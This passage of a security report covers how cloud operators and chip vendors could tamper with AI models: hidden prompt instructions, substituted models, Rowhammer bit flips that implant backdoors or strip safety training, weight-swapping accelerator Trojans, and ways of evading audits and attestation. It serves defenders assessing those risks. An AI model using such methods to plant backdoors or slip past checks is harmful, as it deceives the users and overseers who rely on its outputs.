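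AMD's signature check was safe only if its key stayed secret, but the key AMD used was an example printed in a public document from NIST, the American standards agency. AMD used it from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation, according to Openwall's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025). A contributor there suggested that AMD's engineers did not realise the key had to be secret, so they chose a standard one that others had already tested. This innocent explanation is plausible, but a saboteur could have chosen the same key and offered the same explanation.

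According to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*, AMD said that an attacker needs local administrator privileges. Only trusted staff should have those in the ministry's building, but the laboratory's cloud operator normally has them too. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds that the flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and that a complete fix requires a BIOS upgrade (new start-up firmware) from the server maker. A buyer that the server maker had cut off might therefore be unable to fix the flaw completely.

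Vendors often learn of such mistakes before their customers do. A government that received early reports could exploit the flaws before a patch existed, so the European Union's proposed cloud rules would exclude foreign-controlled providers whose home state requires such reports.

### The Supermicro report and the record on accelerators

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021.

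Nobody has publicly shown one of the altered boards. If the attack was as widespread as Bloomberg described, many people would have had the chance to find one, so the lack of one counts heavily against the report. The method is feasible, as the NSA's interceptions show.

Nobody has publicly shown a deliberately planted flaw in a commercial AI accelerator. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no hardware Trojan of any kind had been reported in practice. Warnings about accelerators, such as those in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe what a hypothetical Trojan could do, including how it could affect a model's answers.

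The silence is some reassurance, but not much. Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance of a planted flaw at 10 per cent, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the public would have heard of it by now. Both figures are invented. Hearing nothing lowers the ministry's estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. To lower it much further, somebody would have to look in a way that was likely to find the flaw.

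### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to look for a hardware Trojan is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on four generations of chips. Such chips consist largely of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation, with inactive filler cells between them.

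*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they changed the design files instead. For each chip, one team made ten changes at random positions. Four made the chip appear to have an extra logic cell, and six made it appear to have the wrong type of cell. The other team, which did not know where the changes were, ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the files.

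| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

A smaller number of nanometres (nm) means a newer generation with smaller circuits. The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms in 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. However, a skilled attacker would look for a pair of cells that are hard to tell apart rather than choose replacements at random.

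Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out whether better microscopes would solve this problem. Their software locates the vias (tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots) in each cell. It averages up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove the effects of dust and noise, then measures how closely the patterns of different types match. On the original test, it found every change. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips but many more on the 65 nm chip, where it often mistook other bright spots for vias.

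The same study found pairs of cells with different functions but identical patterns of vias. The 28 nm chip had five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one each. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs, but some had very similar patterns. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish identical patterns. The researchers expect the problem to be worse in newer generations, which is a bad sign for accelerators, because their circuits are much smaller than those in any of these chips.

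To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, they designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, gave every program full control of the processor. They tested it only in simulation. The backdoor has no trigger, so it would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program did something forbidden, and hiding it would take many more swaps.

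As a defence, the researchers redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine types of cell in its indistinguishable pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer look like the cells they replaced. Only the vendor can take this precaution, and it does not protect against changes to dopants. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that inspectors can see dopant changes if they remove more layers, at an estimated 16 times the cost of stopping at the metal wiring.

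AI tools can help with the comparison. Researchers have trained neural networks to pick out cells and vias in microscope images, and one group placed known cells in a chip as training examples so that it could train its software without a trusted chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum, Steffen Becker, one of Puschner's co-authors, thought machine learning could probably catch the three changes the team missed. Such tools are most useful where noise and dirt hide a real difference between two cells, and do not help where the cells look the same.

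Scale is a bigger obstacle for accelerators. The area that Puschner and colleagues examined on the 28 nm chip was less than a square millimetre, while an Nvidia H100's main chip measures 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph the whole H100 chip, and the original software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's circuits are also smaller, so they would need more detailed images. Microscopes built for imaging chips are faster. Inspectors could also examine only the most sensitive areas, such as the circuits that check firmware signatures, but they would then miss a Trojan anywhere else.

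### Power, timing and infrared

Inspectors can also compare chips without destroying them. Extra circuits draw a little power and may slow signals on nearby wires, so an altered chip might differ measurably from a clean one. The comparison works best against large Trojans, and it needs a chip known to be clean. Becker and colleagues ask how anyone would get one. If every chip of a model has the same Trojan, they all give the same readings.

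Small Trojans can also be hard to detect because they add less to a chip's power use than it normally varies. In A2, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor's average power varied by up to three microwatts between measurements. An H100 can draw 700 watts, more than a billion times as much as the trigger.

Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can image the inside of a chip from the back without damaging it. This could let the ministry check every chip, at least during installation, but the images are coarse. The light has a wavelength of about a micrometre or more, and the average cell on the 28 nm chip was only about 0.8 micrometres across. An infrared image could reveal a substituted chip or a large block of added circuits, but it could not reliably show that one cell had replaced another. Some X-ray methods can give much sharper three-dimensional images,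 but according to Dorschel and colleagues they still need a particle accelerator as their source.

Another approach is to try to set the Trojan off. *COVERT* (2026) proposes a statistical way to activate unusual events inside off-the-shelf hardware, which would suit a buyer without the design files. The method is more promising against Trojans triggered by rare internal events than against those triggered by a long secret number, which no tester could guess.

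### How many chips to destroy

If somebody has altered a fraction p of the chips, and inspectors choose n of them at random and take them apart, the chance that at least one of those is an altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of chips are altered and 300 are destroyed for inspection, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A ministry with 10,000 accelerators would lose 3 per cent of them. It could save money by starting with chips that have already failed. At a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, it would have 300 failed chips in about four months, and an attacker could hardly predict which ones would fail.

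The 95 per cent chance holds only if inspectors always recognise the change. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of recognising it in each altered chip they inspect, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, and the ministry would need to destroy about 600 chips to raise it to 95 per cent again. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the altered chips probably all contain the same change, so inspectors who cannot recognise it in one will miss it in the others too.

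Sampling is also unlikely to catch an attack that alters only a few chips. If somebody has altered one chip in 10,000, inspecting 300 gives a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Imaging 300 whole chips at Puschner's speed would take about a thousand years of microscope time, so the ministry could inspect each one only briefly.

A Trojan in the mask, by contrast, is in every chip. If the inspectors can recognise it, one chip is enough, and taking apart another 299 adds little. Comparing chips with one another won't reveal it, because they all match. The inspectors need an independent record of what the circuit should look like. The method of Puschner and colleagues uses the design files that were sent to the factory.

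The ministry does not have those files, which are among the vendor's most valuable secrets. A thief could use them to copy the chip or look for weaknesses in it. Without the files, the ministry's inspectors would have a picture of billions of transistors but no record of which ones belong there. They could try to work out what every circuit does, but on a chip this size that would take far more work than the imaging.

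Even a buyer with the design files could check only whether the factory followed them. If the vendor planted the Trojan in its own design, the chip would still match the files. Chip imaging is therefore much more useful to Nvidia, which might want to check the factory's work, than to a ministry that distrusts the company.

Tampering in transit is easier for the buyer to check for. The ministry can anonymously buy a few servers of the same model through an unrelated dealer and compare their boards and firmware with those in its own delivery. An implant added to one consignment should show up as a difference, unless it is hidden inside a chip that looks normal from outside.

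### Firmware review and government centres

Firmware is easier to inspect than circuits, because reviewers can copy it, read it and run it under observation without destroying anything. They search it for hidden commands, weak encryption and ways round the signature check. The search is slower and more error-prone when they don't have the source code and must work backwards from the machine code. AI tools reduce the work in both cases because they can read far more code than people can. Reviewers may be unable to tell whether a flaw was planted or accidental, but the ministry needs it fixed either way.

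Britain went further than most countries in reviewing a foreign supplier. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its network equipment for the British government. They could read source code that Huawei did not show to ordinary customers. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw it.

The centre found many serious defects, but had trouble confirming that the source code it read was the code running in British networks. When its staff rebuilt the software from the source, they could not reliably reproduce Huawei's finished version. In 2019, the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think they came from interference by the Chinese state.

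American restrictions on Huawei then made Britain's years of inspecting its equipment much less useful. In May 2020, the United States limited Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in equipment containing the replacement chips. In July, the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

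A similar centre for accelerators would need to review the firmware again for every update, which would delay security patches. It could find a Trojan in the circuits only if the vendor also handed over its design files and the buyer's experts could understand them.

Huawei accepted inspection because it wanted to sell to British telephone companies that might otherwise have bought from other suppliers. A single ministry buying 10,000 accelerators has much less influence over Nvidia, whose chips are in short supply. Several governments could share a centre and make access to it a condition of their purchases, which would also spread the cost of the specialists and microscopes. They would still have to trust one another's inspectors, some of whom might work for intelligence services that would rather exploit a flaw than report it, as Swiss intelligence did with Crypto AG.

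## How control of the hardware can change what a model does

An operator controls the machine, so it can change a model's answers without a hidden circuit. This is harder for a chip vendor, because it designed the chip without knowing which models the buyer would run. The table lists five ways to change a model's behaviour, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Method | Access needed | What the user might notice | Evidence |
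|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a smaller or compressed model | Control of the model service | Slightly worse answers, or nothing | Audits of commercial services |
| Slow the model down | Control of the service or network | Longer waits | No public case of deliberate use against a state |
| Change prompts or answers | The text in readable form on the server | Odd wording or a consistent slant | Laboratory tests |
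| Alter stored weights | Write access to memory, or a way to cause memory faults | Anything from nonsense to nothing | Laboratory tests, some with real memory faults |
| Swap weights inside the chip | A hardware Trojan, and a way to program it later | Wrong answers only when a trigger appears | A laboratory demonstration on a commercial design |

### Serving a cheaper model

When a customer pays for answers from a named model, the provider controls which model its servers load. The provider could substitute a smaller model from the same family or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but 35 gigabytes at four bits. The four-bit copy fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 instead of two, so a provider may substitute it to save money, without any government involvement.

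Customers would struggle to notice the mildest substitutions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of text classifier to tell each of four open models, by its answers, from copies compressed to eight bits per weight. With 10,000 training examples per version, the classifiers were right 48 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier distinguished unrelated models about 98 per cent of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80 per cent. Four-bit compression can leave traces, but *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an auditor needs the right kind of prompt to find them.

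Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or compression, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were correct. The researchers also describe how a dishonest provider could evade an audit, for example by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

There is evidence of substitution in commercial services. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically different from those of the weights Meta had published. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One claimed to sell access to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but its answers to two sets of test questions differed statistically from those of the official models.

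A statistical difference does not prove fraud, because different settings or an undisclosed instruction to the model could also cause it. The most likely motive for secretly substituting a model is money rather than politics. Still, a provider that can secretly substitute a cheaper model could also substitute one at a government's request.

Model substitution mostly threatens customers who buy answers. The laboratory rents whole machines and loads its own model, so the operator would have to interfere with the laboratory's software to replace that model.

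### The soft kill switch

Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, uses the term "soft kill switch" to describe a supplier delaying a model's replies, quietly lowering its accuracy or replacing the best version with an older one. Gupta warns that a 200-millisecond delay could make a military targeting system fail, while the provider could plausibly deny responsibility. The article is an opinion piece, and in its examples of real interference, such as Starlink in Ukraine, the supplier openly refused service rather than quietly degrading it.

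An operator could easily use its control plane to put one customer's requests at the back of the queue, give them fewer chips or send them to a compressed model. Slower or worse responses can also have innocent explanations, such as busy servers, a software update or failing memory. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might reroute requests to a different version of a model just because the one requested is overloaded.

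A small loss of accuracy is hard to establish. Suppose the ministry uses a model over the internet that normally gets 90 per cent of its test questions right, and the operator lowers this to 88 per cent. The ministry would need to ask about 3,800 questions before the change and another 3,800 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the drop from luck, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Repeating the same questions would reduce the number needed, but the operator might learn to recognise them. Even a clear result would not show that anyone had made the model worse on purpose.

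Like a planted flaw, hidden degradation is little use in bargaining. It is more useful in a crisis, when a few days of poor performance matter and nobody has time to investigate. Gupta proposes that contracts require suppliers to disclose material changes in capability or accuracy. A secret downgrade would then breach the contract, but the buyer would still need evidence of it.

The ministry's own machines are harder to slow down from outside. The vendor would have to use a driver or firmware update, which the ministry could refuse to install. Nvidia openly used this method to limit cryptocurrency mining.

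### Changing prompts and answers

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the data centre, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the text before the model can process it. The server's operator can then add a hidden instruction to the prompt and edit the answer before sending it back. If a ministry used a model on such a server for translation, the operator could tell the model to soften any threats made by a particular government. The translations would still read well, and an official who did not know the original language would have little reason to doubt them.

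Cai and colleagues tested a harmless version of this by giving three open models, made by Google, Mistral and Alibaba, a hidden instruction stating that they were Llama, developed by Meta. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often. But the instruction did not always work, and some answers contradicted it by naming Mistral as the real developer. A model's answers can therefore reveal a hidden instruction, especially one that conflicts with what the model learned in training.

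This looks like the most practical of the five methods for an operator that wants to influence particular answers. It requires no knowledge of the weights, and the same instruction will often keep working after the laboratory releases a new version of its model. The laboratory could compare the answers with those from a copy of the model on a trusted machine, but if the operator alters only a few sensitive requests, the laboratory would detect the change only if it compared the answers to those requests.

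### Why one bit can matter so much

An operator with administrator access to an unprotected machine can also change the weights. The simplest way is to copy the model, train the copy further on examples of the desired behaviour and load it in place of the original. The laboratory could detect this by comparing the loaded weights with its own copy, if it trusts the machine to report them accurately. Researchers have mostly studied much smaller changes that someone could make in memory after the model has loaded.

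The effect of changing a single bit depends on which bit it is. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For most numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(stored exponent − 15)

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of about −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. The exponent is stored with 15 added, so −4 is stored as 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes this to 11011, or 27. The power of two is then 27 − 15 = 12, and the weight becomes −1.75 × 2¹², or −7,168.

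| Bit flipped | New weight | Effect on size |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.109375 | None |
| Lowest fraction bit | −0.109436 | 0.06% larger |
| Third-highest fraction bit | −0.117188 | 7% larger |
| Highest exponent bit | −7,168 | 65,536 times larger |

A neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With an input of 0.5, this weight would normally contribute about −0.05 to the total. After the exponent flip it contributes −3,584, which usually outweighs the rest of the sum, so the next layer receives a very wrong number. Most weights in a trained network are between −1 and 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them far larger in magnitude.

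Compressing a model's weights limits the damage a flipped bit can do. If a model stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers, the highest bit is worth 128 of the 256 steps in their range. A flip can make a small weight about as large as the largest weights that share its scaling factor, but not thousands of times larger than those.

### Memory faults in real GPUs

In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The neighbouring rows may belong to another program. An operator can write to the memory directly and so rarely needs this attack, but another customer sharing the same GPU might use it.

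Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the attack on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits they could flip and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, which were between 57 and 80 per cent accurate before the attack. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and in the worst of 50 attempts per model they cut accuracy to about 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible answers. The other two hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These results match the worked example, but the researchers had turned off error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair single errors.

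The following year, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used memory faults to take control of the tables that determine which program can use which part of the GPU's memory. This let them read and change other programs' data and code. They altered one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, and accuracy in the same five classifiers fell to about 0.1 per cent, while running time changed by less than 7 per cent. The weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the cause. ECC was off in this experiment too.

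ECC protects less than Nvidia's advice to enable it implied. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With ECC on, they still took control of the host computer. They also caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. They estimate that this would make a cloud GPU unavailable about 23 per cent of the time.

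The buyer would probably take this for a faulty chip. After nine uncorrectable errors in one section of memory, the A6000 reported a failure that qualifies it for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy. Anyone who could cause such errors could use them as a soft kill switch and blame a hardware defect.

The findings don't yet extend to the ministry's accelerators. GPUThor reports bit flips on four GPU models, all of which use GDDR6 memory. It found none on the tested GPUs that use HBM, the stacked memory in large AI accelerators, or on newer GPUs with GDDR6. However, the number of flips on one model rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, so it would be unwise to assume that HBM is immune.

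### How few bits are enough

Most random bit flips do little harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each weight bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or roughly 200,000 flipped bits per trial. Only 26 trials (5.2 per cent) ended in severe failure. But when the researchers analysed some of those failures, they found single flips that could cause the collapse alone.

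An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs far fewer flips to damage a model than one who cannot. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one chosen flip can reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly zero. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that the damage varies a lot between models. In each of three models, they used five methods to pick 64 promising bits each, then simulated flipping one bit at a time. With the method that did the most damage to Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips cut that model's accuracy by at least half. The same method found no flip that lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by a tenth or more, though another method found three that halved it.

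Other researchers have aimed for less obvious harm. *BitHydra* (2025) used one to four bit flips to make over 90 per cent of prompts produce answers of the maximum permitted length, which slows a model and raises its running costs. *SilentStriker* (2025) used about 50 flips to make answers worse while keeping the text fluent. Coalson and colleagues found that 5 to 25 flips could remove much of the safety training from ten open models. *TFL* (2026) tries to control specific outputs, which most earlier attacks on language models did not attempt.

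A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger, and otherwise leaves it working normally. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, implanted a backdoor in image classifiers by flipping a single bit. According to figures quoted by CISO2CISO, the trigger worked 99.6 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 per cent. No practical accuracy test would detect a loss that small. Li and colleagues used models with full-precision weights, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit backdoor for compressed models.

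These are all laboratory results on models the researchers could study in advance, and many of the bit flips were simulated. For a buyer worried about its supplier, the main lesson is that a hidden mechanism would need to change very little. Storing a few bits or weights takes very little circuitry, which makes a Trojan aimed at a model more plausible.

### A Trojan that swaps weights

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built such a Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, an American chip company. They ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, so they did not need a factory. The Trojan targeted a model that recognised German traffic signs.

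Accelerator designers usually don't know which models their chips will run, and the model may not exist yet. The researchers therefore proposed a Trojan that does nothing until someone programs it. The attack has four stages:

- Somebody adds the Trojan to the accelerator's design before manufacture.
- Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the model and works out which weights to change.
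- The attacker loads the replacement weights, and the places where they belong, into the Trojan.
- When the model runs, the Trojan substitutes those weights as they enter the chip.

The copy of the model in main memory never changes, so comparing it with the original finds nothing wrong.

The tested version of the Trojan replaced 30 weights. When a stop sign carried a pattern covering 6.25 per cent of the image, the model misclassified it as a right-of-way sign in 78 per cent of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as without the Trojan. The extra circuits enlarged the design by 0.24 per cent and did not slow it down. The researchers did not need the original training data to prepare the backdoor, and used 30 photographs of stop signs that they had taken in their own city.

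Extending the attack from this model to a large language model would be a big step, because a language model may be spread over many chips and its software can change where each weight is stored. Shuffling the order in which weights enter the chip would stop this Trojan from finding its targets. Warnecke and colleagues expect the attack to work on chips with fixed circuits too, such as Google's TPU accelerators, but they did not test one. Comparing the chip's outputs with those of the same model run in software could reveal that something was wrong, but not where the backdoor was or what triggered it.

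### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who wants to steer a model precisely by changing its weights normally has to know their values and where each one is stored. An operator can read both from an unprotected machine. A chip designer normally knows neither when it finishes the design, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a vendor could plant a Trojan in advance to bias a particular model.

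This protection is weaker if the ministry runs an open model, because anyone can download the weights. Training the model further on private documents may not help much. Wang and colleagues chose bits that damage public language models when flipped, then flipped the bits at the same positions in image-and-text models built on them. For Llama-2 and Mistral, most of these flips still caused damage, even though the attacker had not examined the new weights. Warnecke and colleagues' backdoor also kept a high success rate through 20 rounds of further training. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a way to steer a language model by knowing only its architecture, not its weights or data.

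A vendor such as Nvidia also has an advantage over an ordinary chip designer because it writes much of the software that arranges weights in memory, so it may be able to predict where a popular open model's weights will be stored.

Models change faster than chips, though. The ministry might keep its accelerators for five years and replace its model every year. The Trojan would need new instructions each time, most likely delivered in a driver or firmware update. If the ministry refuses updates and keeps its machines off outside networks, the vendor will struggle to adapt the Trojan to each new model.

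Crude sabotage avoids most of these difficulties. The GPUBreach experiment broke five models by changing one instruction in a shared library that the vendor writes. A vendor could put a similar fault in an update and have it activate on a certain date. The ministry would quickly notice if a model began producing blank lines or random answers, and Wang and colleagues found that damaged models often gave the same output to most questions. To restore the service, the ministry would still have to find an older, clean version of the software, or other chips if the fault were in the circuits.

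So the likely threat depends on who the supplier is. The laboratory should worry most that its operator will read or alter its work, because a hidden instruction or a retrained copy can change selected answers without drawing attention. The ministry has less reason to fear that a distant vendor will subtly bias its translations. The vendor could more realistically make the machines fail when it chooses, which requires no knowledge of the model.

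## How attestation limits the operator, and why it still trusts the vendor

Confidential virtual machines are meant to stop an operator from reading the laboratory's weights, editing its prompts or loading a different model. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, which lets several customers share one physical server. A confidential one runs inside a trusted execution environment, where the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software cannot read. The laboratory uses attestation to check from another country that it is dealing with such a machine and not an ordinary one imitating it. It can withhold the key that decrypts its weights until the check succeeds.

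### The parties to the check

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the agreed names for the roles in attestation. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

| Role | Task | Who does it for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential virtual machine and its GPU |
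| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The laboratory, the cloud company or a chip vendor |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The laboratory's key service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | AMD or Intel for the processor, Nvidia for the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values the evidence should match | The laboratory for its own software, the vendors for firmware and drivers, often the cloud company for start-up firmware |

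One company can fill several roles. Nvidia endorses its GPUs, publishes their reference values and runs a verifier for them.

### From start-up to key release

The laboratory first builds a system image, which contains the operating system, the drivers and the program that runs the model. It computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes. It then encrypts the weights, sends them to the operator with the image, and keeps the key. The image must contain no secrets, because the operator can read it.

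When the virtual machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The results go into a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", each step computes

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

If the operator replaces the operating system, the final value will be wrong, and nothing that loads later can correct it. Designers have to make sure that the measurements cover the operating system. On AMD's system, the hardware normally measures only the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Designers can store hashes of the operating system's start-up files inside that firmware, so that the hardware measures them too.

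The GPU has to be checked separately. Intel (2026) explains in its guide to GPU attestation that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment. The confidential virtual machine has to collect evidence from the GPU, exchange keys with it and send it data over an encrypted channel.

The verifier now issues a challenge, a previously unused random number. The processor and the GPU each sign a report that includes their measurements and is tied to this number, so the operator cannot reuse an old clean report. The virtual machine also creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its report. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ties the connection to the software the report describes. Otherwise, the operator could show the laboratory one machine's report and connect the laboratory to another machine.

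A signature is useful only if the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier therefore follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the vendor's root key. On an AMD processor, an intermediate AMD key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. Nvidia's GPUs use a chain of five certificates. The verifier also checks whether the vendor has revoked any certificate in the chain.

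Next, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values, which Nvidia publishes in separate signed files for the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU). The verifier also checks that debugging features are off, since they could expose the contents of memory.

If everything matches, the laboratory's key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the virtual machine can decrypt it, and sends it to that machine. The machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory, passes them to the GPU and starts answering requests. If any check fails, the laboratory keeps the key. According to Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier should reject the evidence if it is stale, if any firmware is unexpected or if a certificate has been revoked.

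This protection reduces an H100's computing speed by less than 5 per cent, according to an Nvidia figure that Trask and colleagues cite.

### What the operator can still do

| What the operator tries | What happens if the system works as designed |
|---|---|
| Read the weights in memory or copy them from disk | It gets encrypted data |
| Start different software | The software runs, but its measurements are wrong and it gets no key |
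| Change the weights in memory | The hardware detects the change or the machine fails |
| Read or edit prompts | It fails if the user's encrypted connection ends inside the virtual machine, and succeeds if it ends at the operator's gateway |
| Observe when and how much the machine works | It partly succeeds |
| Slow the machine, cut its network, switch it off or refuse to start it | It succeeds |

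The row on prompts depends on whether requests are decrypted at the gateway. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes both designs. Decrypting at the gateway is simpler, but it lets the operator insert the kind of hidden instruction described in the previous section. Before sending anything confidential, the laboratory's customers need to check the attestation report themselves or rely on the laboratory to check it.

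Some information leaks even from a system that works as designed. A 2026 security review, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that Nvidia's driver encrypts the messages it sends to the GPU's control processor, but not the data describing the queue that holds them. Nvidia's design is also not meant to protect against side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use.

A correct start-up report does not show that the software is free of bugs. If the program that runs the model has a flaw, an attacker could break in later without changing the start-up measurements. The laboratory's own program might also write prompts to a log that the operator can read.

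Attestation offers almost no protection against a cut-off. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, the party that launched the machine had one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. The operator also keeps the soft kill switch, because it still decides how much network capacity and processor time the machine gets. With attestation, however, an operator that cuts the laboratory off doesn't keep a usable copy of the laboratory's model. The same applies to a host state that seizes the building, unless it can extract the keys from the hardware, a physical attack that the next section covers.

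### What if operator and vendor work together?

Trask and colleagues are explicit that a trusted execution environment protects a customer only if the operator and the hardware manufacturer do not collude. The two would have to work together to read the customer's data or fake a result.

The simplest way for the vendor and operator to collude requires no flaw in any chip. The vendor creates a signing key on an office computer, certifies that it belongs to a genuine chip and gives it to the operator. The operator runs the laboratory's software image on an unprotected server and uses the key to sign the report the laboratory expects. The challenge is fresh, the certificates are valid and every measurement matches, so the laboratory sends the decryption key for its weights, and the operator copies that key from the server's memory.

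AMD already creates some signing keys centrally. A cloud company that enrols with AMD can use keys derived from a seed that AMD keeps, which makes it easier to move virtual machines between chips. Amazon's confidential virtual machines sign their reports with such a key. AMD could therefore, in principle, sign a report for a machine that does not exist.

The vendor could also write firmware that leaks data and publish its hash as an approved reference value. Attestation would then correctly show that the approved firmware was running. Trask and colleagues reply that the processor's closed firmware is identical for every user, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. This is a good answer to the threat of an operator acting alone, but the attestation report gives a version number for this firmware, and a vendor could presumably sign two different builds with the same number.

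The chip's circuits are even harder to check, because the measurements cover only code and settings. The weakened random-number generator that Becker and colleagues designed, for example, would not change any measurement. If the virtual machine used it to create its temporary keys, an eavesdropper might guess the private key and use it to decrypt the key to the weights when the laboratory sends it.

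Outside researchers can't examine much of the GPU's side of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the driver's kernel module is the only open-source component. For the parts the researchers could not test, the paper offers informed speculation about how they work.

How likely collusion is depends on whether one government has power over both companies. Suppose the operator and the vendor each have a chance of betraying the laboratory on their own initiative, a and b, and there is a chance c that one government compels both. The chance that both act against the laboratory is

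c + (1 − c)ab

If a and b are each 10 per cent, an invented figure, the result is 1 per cent when c is zero. When c is 5 per cent, the result rises to about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared government. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so a laboratory that rents from an American cloud gets little reassurance from their being separate companies.

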